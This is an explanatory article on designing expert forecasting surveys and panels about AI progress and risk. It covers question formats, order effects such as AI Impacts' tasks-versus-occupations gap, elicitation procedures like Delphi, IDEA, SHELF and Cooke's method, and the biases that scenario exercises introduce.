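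These are reasonable expectations, but a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds reduced the experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, their 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 1 in 3,300. The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey about AI progress. In a reply to a critic under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, one of its authors regards the odds result as a problem of measuring low probabilities rather than of phrasing in general, and says that the panel includes tests of framing.

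No outcome can show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million was closer to the truth, so Karger tests the formats on rare events with known rates. During the interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped in this case, but Karger did not know whether examples help on average. In an early experiment with a few hundred people, some formats were more accurate than others for rare events, but Karger was unsure that the result would hold up.

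### Ranges and bins

When the answer is a quantity, such as the cost of training an AI model, experts often give a range and say how sure they are that it contains the true value. Researchers can test this format on questions with known answers by measuring the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. When people give a 90% range directly, the hit rate is typically about 50%.

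Knowing the subject does not necessarily reduce overconfidence. Information technology professionals who answered questions about their own industry centered their ranges closer to the truth than students did, but they also made them narrower, so they were about as overconfident as the students. The requested level of confidence also matters. In one comparison, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right, and 50% ranges were too wide.

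Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that the bias varied greatly with how the question was asked. One format asks for an 80% range in a single question. Another asks separately for a number the respondent is 90% sure is below the true value and a number they are 90% sure is above it. Each limit leaves out 10%, so the two formats should give the same range. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman's respondents were less overconfident when asked for the limits separately. Where researchers compared 80% ranges, those from the single question contained the true value 39% of the time, and those from separate limits 57%.

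Considering the limits separately probably helps because people search their memory twice, first for reasons the true number might be low and then for reasons it might be high. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight, and 57% is still far short of 80%.

A three-point question adds a best guess to the two limits. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared it with a version in four steps:

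1. What is the lowest value that is realistic?
2. What is the highest value that is realistic?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your two limits?

In the three-point version, the researchers set the confidence level, for example 80%, and the expert chooses limits to match it. In the four-step version, the expert chooses the limits first and then judges how likely they are to contain the true value, which seems easier. But one expert may give a 60% range and another a 95% range, so an analyst has to rescale the answers before combining them.

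Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 specialists in public health or ecology, who estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on previous research, but the earlier studies had different participants and questions. Their direct comparison of the two versions is better evidence. It favored the four-step version by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

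Another approach is to divide all possible values into bins and have the expert spread 100% probability across them. For METR's time horizon at the end of next year, the bins might be under 40 hours, 40 to 160 hours, 160 to 640 hours, and over 640 hours. An analyst can then derive a 90% range by trimming 5% of the probability from each end. In a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, Haran had the same people use three formats and found that bins gave significantly higher hit rates than either direct 90% ranges or separate estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles. With bins, people have to consider values they would otherwise ignore.

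The bins can also influence the answer. Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, reports a randomized experiment with about 4,000 German householders in September 2020. Some assigned probabilities to bins for the next year's inflation rate, with the bins ranging from below −12% to above 12%. Others gave a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, from which Pavlova constructed a triangular distribution. The average expectation was 2.09% with bins and 4.31% with the three values. The standard deviation of a typical person's forecast was 1.84 percentage points with bins and 0.87 with the three values.

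Bins centered on zero may have pulled the answers toward zero, and a wide scale may have encouraged people to spread their percentages. Pavlova compares the formats only with each other, not with later inflation, so the experiment shows that the format affected the answers but not which answers were more accurate. Of those who received the simpler question, 13.4% did not answer, compared with 6.7% for the bins.

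A higher hit rate does not prove that forecasts are more accurate overall, since a range of one second to a thousand years for the length of tasks that AI will do would always contain the true value. The experiments on ranges show that some formats reduce overconfidence, which helps because most ranges are too narrow. To show that the forecasts have become more useful, researchers would also have to report how wide the ranges are and how close the best guesses are to the true values.

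A question's format can also improve the consistency of answers. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble on a certain date. In one format, respondents gave probabilities for five bins. In the other, they gave the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The first format corresponds to fixed-years questions and the second to fixed-probabilities questions, with exchange rates in place of dates.

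Participants answered the same questions in the first and fifth surveys of the series, with the formats reversed. Individuals' accuracy scores in those two surveys correlated at .58 with fixed probabilities and at .26 with bins. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in people's other scores with fixed probabilities and 17% with bins. Fixed probabilities are therefore better for identifying who forecasts well. Zhu and colleagues used a different accuracy score for each format, so these figures do not show that forecasts made with fixed probabilities were closer to the truth. People also made more mistakes with fixed probabilities. Some gave their five values in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve.

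### Choices a designer can defend

In a large survey, the safest choice is a split sample, which randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. The designer can then publish the result for each version along with the combined result, so readers can see how much the answers depend on the form of the question. Weighting the two versions equally is reasonable until researchers know which is more accurate, which they can learn only by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Averaging doesn't remove an error that both versions share, so if both place an event too late, the average will also be too late.

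Small panels have too few experts to split between two forms of a question. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 years. In a survey of 1,000 people, the difference between two random halves has a standard error of about 1.3 years. In a panel of 16, the standard error is 10 years, and even a gap like the one in AI Impacts' survey could easily be due to chance. With a small panel, researchers could instead ask every expert both forms, point out where the answers conflict, and let the expert revise them. The second answer would not be independent of the first, but this matters little if the aim is to reach one coherent belief rather than measure the framing effect.

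Where only one form is practical, the choice can be based on the decision that depends on the forecast. A ministry planning its 2030 budget needs the probability that a capability will exist by then. Respondents give this probability directly when they answer a fixed-years question, and it can later be scored with a Brier score. Fixed probabilities are better for an engineer who wants to know how early and how late a power plant might need replacing. Either form should let respondents answer "never", since a curve fitted to their answers will otherwise give a date even for those who think the event will never happen.

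Anyone who repeats a survey has a strong reason to keep the old wording, even if it has faults, because new wording makes the answers harder to compare with those from earlier years. In 2023 AI Impacts revised two questions without losing that comparison by giving some respondents the old version and the rest the new one.

For rare events, a designer could ask some respondents for percentages and others for odds, vary the examples, and include a few risks with known rates to see which respondents and formats come close to those rates. For quantities, experiments with experts give reasonable support for asking separately for a lower limit, an upper limit, a best guess and a confidence rating. A designer who prefers bins can give different groups different boundaries. An online form can catch many of the mistakes that Zhu and colleagues and AI Impacts found by asking respondents to check a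 probability that falls over time or a 5th percentile that is higher than the median.

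## Choosing the order of questions, estimates and discussion

Experts can answer the same question differently depending on what they answered, read or heard beforehand. This is called an order effect. In a survey it usually comes from earlier questions, while in an expert panel it can also come from colleagues' estimates and arguments.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

An order effect may cause the largest unexplained gap in AI Impacts' surveys, between forecasts for all tasks and forecasts for all occupations. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date of 2047 came from the question about tasks. A second group, chosen at random, answered the same kind of question about the automation of every occupation, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor". Its 50% date was 2116, according to the final version of the paper by Grace and colleagues.

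The two dates should be close, and if anything the date for occupations should be earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, and people also do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

The 774 people in the second group forecast when machines could take over each of five occupations before they reached the question about all occupations. The first four were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. For the fifth, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Many chose work close to their own. Grace and colleagues put 91 of the written answers under computing and mathematics, 77 under the sciences and 56 under healthcare.

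AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answer at each step in the first survey. The two columns show answers from different people, since half answered fixed-probabilities questions and the other half answered fixed-years questions.

| Question, in order | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
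| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| An occupation among the last | 100 | 0% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks (separate group) | 40 | 10% |

The group asked about all tasks gave a probability for 20 years ahead a thousand times higher than the other group's. The table also contains a contradiction, because the median wait was 90 years for all occupations to become automatable but 100 years for one of those occupations. Some respondents probably gave an earlier date for all occupations than for that one. These medians come directly from the answers, so the curves that AI Impacts fits to its data cannot have caused the gap.

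The gap has persisted in every survey since. AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 researchers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the new dates:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
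| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The date for occupations has also moved much more, first 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then 18 years earlier. These swings suggest that respondents have no settled view of the date.

AI Impacts also estimates a date in a third way, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI has come toward human-level performance since they began working in it, and assuming that progress continues at the same rate. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the question about tasks and 93 from the question about occupations. This only weakly supports the earlier of those two dates, because a projection for one area of AI is little evidence of when AI will be able to perform surgery or drive trucks.

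### Four explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They list several possible causes, some more plausible than others.

Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who expected a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for occupations. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain much. In 2023 the forecast for all tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so on a straight line it would be at about 30% in 2037. The forecast for occupations was only 10% in that year. If disruption alone made the difference, then

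0.30 × P(no disruption) = 0.10

and respondents would have had to see a two-thirds chance of science breaking down within 14 years. The 2016 answers for 20 years ahead would require a chance of 99.9%. An essay by a former AI Impacts employee, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, adds that most respondents probably did not read the wording closely enough to notice the difference.

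Another possibility is that respondents treated a question about feasibility as one about adoption. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, but the phrase "full automation of labor" suggests an economy in which machines have already taken the jobs. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire strengthens this impression by asking how likely it is that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. Sarma and colleagues, who are professional analysts, describe the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents read it this way too, they expected people to keep working for decades in jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply.

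The word "task" may cause the gap. A task can sound narrow and well specified, like translating a page, whereas a job includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. Some respondents may also count physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its questions by having people say aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey. Grace and colleagues say this testing made them suspect differences of interpretation, including those over physical work and adoption. The former employee's best guess is also that the gap comes from what people imagine a task to be. A reader of the essay suggests instead that some researchers give a later date because full automation would put machines in charge of firms and governments. But machines that can do every task can also manage and govern, so this explains the gap only if the word "task" leads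 people to overlook that.

The last possible explanation is the order of the questions. After giving 50 years for AI researchers and 100 for the hardest job they could think of, respondents may feel they have to give a late date for all jobs to be consistent. Naming the hardest job also makes them look for obstacles, which nobody asked the other group to do. Respondents who are unsure what "all occupations" covers may also treat the examples they have just seen as typical.

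The group asked about all tasks also saw examples first. Each person forecast four tasks drawn at random from a list of 39, and the combined forecasts gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. The other group's examples included surgeon and AI researcher, which both received later dates than any task on the list. The group asked about all tasks therefore reached the main question after considering mostly easy examples, while the other group had considered some very hard ones.

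The random draw allows a partial test with existing data. Some respondents drew folding laundry and assembling Lego, and others drew wiring a house or solving a famous open problem in mathematics. If those with harder tasks gave later dates for all tasks, the examples influenced the answer. The former employee proposes this comparison in the essay. It would not show how much of the gap comes from examples, because no one drew a full set of occupations.

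### An experiment to separate them

A new survey of about 1,600 researchers could test the explanations by varying three things independently:

- The main question is about all tasks or about all occupations.
- It comes first, after four tasks, or after the usual sequence of occupations.
- The sentence about undisrupted science is present or absent.

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions, with about 133 people in each. Respondents who start with the main question answer the questions about examples afterward, so everyone spends about the same time on the survey. At the end, all respondents forecast adoption by saying when they expect machines to be doing most of the work in question.

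| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Dates are late after the occupations, whichever main question follows | Order |
| Dates are late for "all occupations", wherever the question stands | Wording |
| Dates are earlier whenever the sentence about science is present | Undisrupted science |
| The date for "all occupations" is about the same as the date for adoption | Adoption read into feasibility |

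Several of these could be true at once, and the design can measure each separately. It can also show whether they interact, for example whether the sequence delays the date for occupations but not the date for tasks. The sample is large enough. Suppose most people's answers in years are within a factor of three of the typical answer, a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Comparing tasks with occupations, with 800 people on each side, would then give a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/800) = 0.025, or about 6%. The gap to be explained is nearly fourfold, from 24 years to 93. AI Impacts already assigns respondents to random paths through its questionnaire, so the extra versions would add little work. One of the 12 versions could keep the old wording and order for comparison with past years.

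Even a clear result would not show which date is more accurate. Thinking about surgeons and salespeople might mislead respondents, or it might correct a hasty first answer. Readers should therefore see both dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty better than 2047 alone, but the pooled figures don't show that much of the spread comes from the questionnaire.

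### Numbers that come before an estimate

Psychologists have studied a simpler order effect, anchoring, for half a century. A number that people have just seen pulls their estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

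Experts are also subject to this effect. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents inspect a house and value it. The agents received the same information except for the listing price, which was $18,000 higher for some than for others. Those who saw the higher price valued the house about $7,000 higher on average. Unlike a number from a wheel, a listing price carries some information about a house, but few agents mentioned it as an influence on their valuation. Experts on a forecasting panel may be influenced in the same way if they see last year's median or a famous colleague's forecast before giving their own estimates.

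It is less clear whether an expert's own best guess works as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who give a range start from their best guess and adjust too little in each direction, which makes the range too narrow. Many guides to elicitation therefore advise asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess.

Experiments have mostly failed to confirm this. In 1991 Richard Block and David Harper found that people who wrote down a best guess before giving a range were less overconfident than those who gave only the range. Soll and Klayman's experiments on separate limits had a similar result, with a further improvement when people gave a middle estimate as well as the two limits. The four-step question that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested asks for the limits first, but their experiment varied who set the level of confidence, so it is not evidence about order.

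Asking for the limits first takes no extra effort and is a reasonable default, though the evidence for it is weak. There is a much stronger case for withholding other people's estimates from experts until they have given their own.

### Estimating alone before talking

In a group, each expert's estimate can become an anchor for everyone else. If the experts write down their estimates before they talk and again afterward, the difference shows what happened in between. Suppose four experts estimate a quantity whose true value later turns out to be 20:

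| | Four estimates | Group average | Error of the average | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 10, 14, 22, 30 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| After discussion | 14, 15, 16, 17 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The discussion made the typical expert more accurate but the group's average less accurate, because the high and low errors had nearly canceled out beforehand and everyone was too low afterward. A facilitator who saw only the second row might take the close agreement as a good sign. With both rows, the organizers can score the averages from before and after the discussion and, over many questions, learn whether discussion helps.

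People also change their answers when they think again, so the difference between the rows is not entirely due to discussion. To isolate its effect, organizers need some experts who give a second estimate after the same interval without hearing from anyone.

The statistical reason for independence is that averaging removes only the errors that experts do not share. If each of n experts has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is

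σ × √(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

For eight experts with σ = 20 years, the standard error is 7 years when the errors are independent and 15 years when ρ = 0.5. Adding more experts would barely help in the second case, since the standard error cannot fall below about 14 years.

Experiments show that discussion can make a group's estimates more accurate or less accurate. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates became more alike, but the group's average did not become more accurate. In a larger online study in 2017, with more than 1,300 people, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that averages improved when everyone was equally connected. Averages could get worse when one central person influenced all the others, which is a good reason for a facilitator to hide who gave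 which estimate.

### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method

Four established procedures all begin with private estimates. They differ in what happens next.

In the Delphi method, the experts never meet. Between rounds, they receive a summary that usually gives the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and experts outside that range explain their reasons. The rounds stop when the answers hardly change, usually after two to four, and the final median becomes the group's forecast. The experts may still disagree. In a Delphi study with 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

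The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, adds a real discussion between two private estimates. Its name stands for its steps:

1. Investigate. The experts clarify what the question means, look up evidence and privately answer it in the four-step form.
2. Discuss. The facilitator shows all the estimates without names. The experts compare reasons and sources, in person or online, and do not have to agree.
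3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the second estimates, usually as a plain average.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to produce a single distribution that the whole group can accept. The experts first receive the same dossier of evidence and answer a practice question. Each then writes down the plausible limits, followed by a median and quartiles (the values the quantity has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and displays the curves together. The experts discuss the differences, then agree on what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing everything they said. The facilitator fits a curve to that judgment, and the experts check what it implies before they accept it.

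This last step makes SHELF quite different from IDEA. The experts judge what an imaginary observer would believe, so they don't have to give up their own opinions, and a decision maker gets one distribution with recorded reasons. But the group settles on that distribution in open discussion, where a confident speaker can have more influence than in IDEA's private second round.

Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, does not need any discussion. Along with the real questions, the experts answer a set of test questions from their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question they give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the shares s that the expert actually achieved on N test questions:

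I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With 20 test questions, an expert gets the perfect score of 1 when the four bins hold 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert with 5 in each bin, whose 90% ranges miss half the time, scores about 0.00014. People who give 90% ranges directly typically miss half the time, so low scores are common. The analyst multiplies each expert's score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, gives no weight to experts below a cutoff, and takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. In practice, one or two experts often determine most of the result.

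### Which procedures are more accurate

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 2001. Delphi beat the simple average of separate individuals' estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups five times, lost once and tied twice. These counts don't show how large the advantage was, and many of the panels were students answering general knowledge questions. In 2011 Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong compared Delphi with face-to-face meetings and two other methods, using 227 participants and ten questions, and found only small differences in accuracy.

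IDEA has been tested on forecasts of real events. Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgments were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. No group used another protocol, so the study shows that the steps help but not that IDEA is better than Delphi. SHELF has been tested much less against known outcomes.

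Cooke's method has the most data, because every application includes test questions. Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi (2021) analyzed about 530 experts and 580 test questions. Their baseline was the average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, reduced the error by 46% from this baseline, and using performance weights reduced it by 65%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining distributions instead of single numbers, which doesn't require test questions.

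Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions works better than weighting them equally. Using the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result makes performance weights look too good. Robert Clemen (2008) left out one test question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be chance. Abigail Colson and Cooke later checked 33 newer studies, and their results favored performance weights more clearly. In AI forecasting, the test questions also have to resolve soon, and an expert who estimates next quarter's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into AI in 2047.

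### Interviews and online forms

Traditionally, an analyst elicits probabilities in a face-to-face interview and can notice when an expert has misread a question or answered carelessly. Online forms are much cheaper. *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?* (Cruickshank, 2018) compared the two with student volunteers, who forecast quantities such as attendance at a basketball game, a film's opening-weekend takings and a day's high temperature. Cruickshank expected the interviews to produce wider ranges and more accurate forecasts, but the differences were not significant where the two modes were directly comparable. The online version was a carefully built interactive survey, so the result does not necessarily apply to other web forms, and a nonsignificant difference does not prove that the modes are equally good.

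Real experts may behave differently. Gregory Nemet, Laura Diaz Anadon and Elena Verdolini (2017) pooled 16 studies in which 169 experts estimated the future costs of energy technologies. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by mail, and their best-case estimates were more optimistic. The studies did not randomly assign experts to these modes, and they differed in other ways. The wider ranges are probably an improvement, since most ranges are too narrow, but the estimates were for costs in 2030 and could not yet be checked.

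For a panel, a sensible compromise is for an analyst to go through one practice question with each expert on a video call, then have the experts answer the remaining questions in an online form.

### A workable sequence

The following sequence is meant for eight experts and four questions, and it takes its private estimates and discussion from IDEA. The minutes are rough planning figures and do not include the organizers' time.

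| Step | Minutes per expert | Hours for eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the definitions and ask what is unclear | 15 | 2 |
| Estimate privately, with the broad question before its parts and limits before best guesses | 20 | 2.7 |
| Write down the main reasons | 10 | 1.3 |
| Discuss the anonymous estimates | 60 | 8 |
| Estimate privately again | 10 | 1.3 |
| Optional: answer ten test questions for weighting | 40 | 5.3 |

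Without the test questions, this takes a little under two hours per expert, or about 15 hours in total. If the organizers want to measure the effect of scenario work, it should come after the first private estimate. The broad question comes first so that the examples can't influence the answer. Experts can still revise their answer after considering the parts, and the organizers should keep both versions.

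Discussion takes more than half of the time, so it is the obvious step to shorten. A written exchange over a few days might take each expert 20 minutes instead of 60, which would save more than five hours across the panel. The second estimate takes little time and is worth keeping, because without it there is no way to measure how the discussion changed the experts' estimates. Test questions are worth the time mainly when the same panel will answer many questions, because the weights from them can be reused.

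A large survey has to use its respondents' time differently. According to AI Impacts, its questionnaire takes about a quarter of an hour, and paying some 2,000 respondents $50 each costs about $100,000. The 2,778 people who answered in 2023 therefore gave roughly 700 hours in total. Randomizing the order of the questions would have added no time, but an hour of discussion for each respondent would have added nearly 2,800 hours.

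## Building scenarios before giving probabilities

Experts can also prepare for an estimate by reading a scenario, writing one, or spending a day discussing several. Advocates hope this will reduce overconfidence, since people who have imagined several futures should be less sure of any one of them. However, psychologists have found that people overestimate the probability of a detailed story, and that listing the ways an event could happen often makes it seem more likely.

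### The conjunction fallacy

Under the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability but never raise it. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is likely, but the probability of the whole scenario is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

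People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman tested forecasters for this at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results in 1983. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability of an event in 1983, and another judged the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.

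| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average without the cause | Average with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The average estimate for an invasion together with a suspension of relations was more than three times the average for a suspension, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that forecasters find it natural to ask how likely a suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland. The answer is a fairly high number, which then anchors their estimate of the probability that both events happen. The effect may have been smaller for oil because a large drop in consumption makes people think of higher prices anyway.

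Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told students about a Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G., so that it no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

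The Istanbul result can be interpreted more charitably, since no forecaster saw both versions and so nobody individually broke the conjunction rule. Mentioning Poland may have reminded people of a real danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one. The two averages contradict each other, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was the likely outcome whether the probability was 0.14% or 0.47%.

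Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but can be very misleading as the main way of estimating it. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they warn that scenarios favor outcomes that a chain of likely steps would produce over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. For example, a forecaster can easily write a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research in five plausible steps. But any of fifty delays could also make the plan fail, and each is too unlikely to be worth its own scenario.

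An organizer can reduce conjunction errors by showing each expert the broad event and the detailed one side by side. People also make far fewer of these errors when they estimate how many cases out of 100 fit each description.

### Support theory

A scenario panel often lists several ways in which one event could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an account of how such lists affect judgment. On their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. The judged probability of A rather than B is

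s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for a description. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the possibilities, or "unpacking" the event, tends to increase its support, and judging each one separately tends to increase the total further.

Suppose an expert's support is 1 for an event and 4 against it, which gives a probability of 20%. If listing ways the event could happen raises the support for it to 1.5, the probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27%. If the expert instead lists ways it could fail to happen, and this raises the support against it to 6, the probability falls to 1/7, or 14%. A panel that explores only how an event might happen is therefore likely to raise its estimates.

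The scenarios people consider first can affect the probabilities they give, even when they have practical experience. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the probability that a lost person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability than those who first considered how the person might still be inside.

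But listing examples does not always raise a probability estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples had no effect and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease was less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The unusual examples probably made them think of too narrow a range of illnesses. These results come from lists inside a single question, so they are less of a challenge to the finding that separate estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. A scenario panel faces that problem when it gives each path its own probability.

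### Canada at 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock described scenario exercises in which political experts imagined various futures for the Japanese economy and ways Canada might break up. The economist Bryan Caplan summarized the findings for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, the average expert's total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

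In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock sorted experts along a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to every subject, to "foxes", who combine many small pieces of knowledge and distrust grand theories. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but in this exercise those who specialized in the country under discussion inflated their probabilities the most. Hedgehogs were more inclined to dismiss the unusual scenarios.

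Probabilities that add up to 158% are an error whatever happens later. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on what happened in two countries. Canada stayed together, so any method that made experts take a breakup more seriously would have hurt their scores. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and the same forecasts might have looked accurate if the vote had gone the other way.

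### An event at 20% whole and 29% in parts

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that someone will steal the weights of a leading AI model (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) by the end of 2028. After a scenario exercise, the expert gives separate probabilities for three ways the first theft could happen by then: 12% for outside hackers, 9% for an employee and 8% for any other route. These add up to 29%, and the organizer has to decide what to do about the difference from the original 20%.

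The usual repair is rescaling, which means multiplying numbers by a common factor until they have the right total. But the organizer can choose different totals to preserve:

| | Hackers | Employee | Other route | Any theft | No theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rescaled to the original 20% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 20% | 80% |
| Parts and "no theft" rescaled to 100% | 11.0% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 26.6% | 73.4% |
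| Parts kept, "no theft" lowered | 12% | 9% | 8% | 29% | 71% |

All three rows are coherent, and arithmetic can't show which is best. The top row is right if the expert's first answer was sound and the exercise inflated every route by the same proportion. But the expert may have forgotten about employees when giving the first answer, which would explain why the other two routes add up to exactly 20%. In that case, 29% is the better estimate, and rescaling to 20% would undo the correction.

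Rescaling can also hide a badly written question. If the routes were "hackers are involved" and "an employee is involved", a hacker who bribed an employee would count under both, so the probabilities of the routes could correctly add up to more than the overall probability. Asking about the first theft and giving rules for mixed cases avoids this. It is usually better to show the expert the 20% and the 29% and ask which should change. Rescaling is a reasonable fallback when the experts are no longer available.

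### The case for scenarios

The strongest argument for scenario work is that people overlook possibilities nobody has mentioned. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the starter, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed about 47% of failures to those three causes and "all other problems" combined, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* cites this study and draws the same conclusion.

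Scenarios might also widen forecasters' ranges, which are usually too narrow. Paul Schoemaker, a leading advocate of scenario planning, reported two experiments in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Business students forecast quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker's explanation is that vivid stories make extreme outcomes easier to believe, and this bias offsets the tendency to be too sure. That may be true, but the two biases may not be the same size, and Tetlock's experts seem to have overcorrected.

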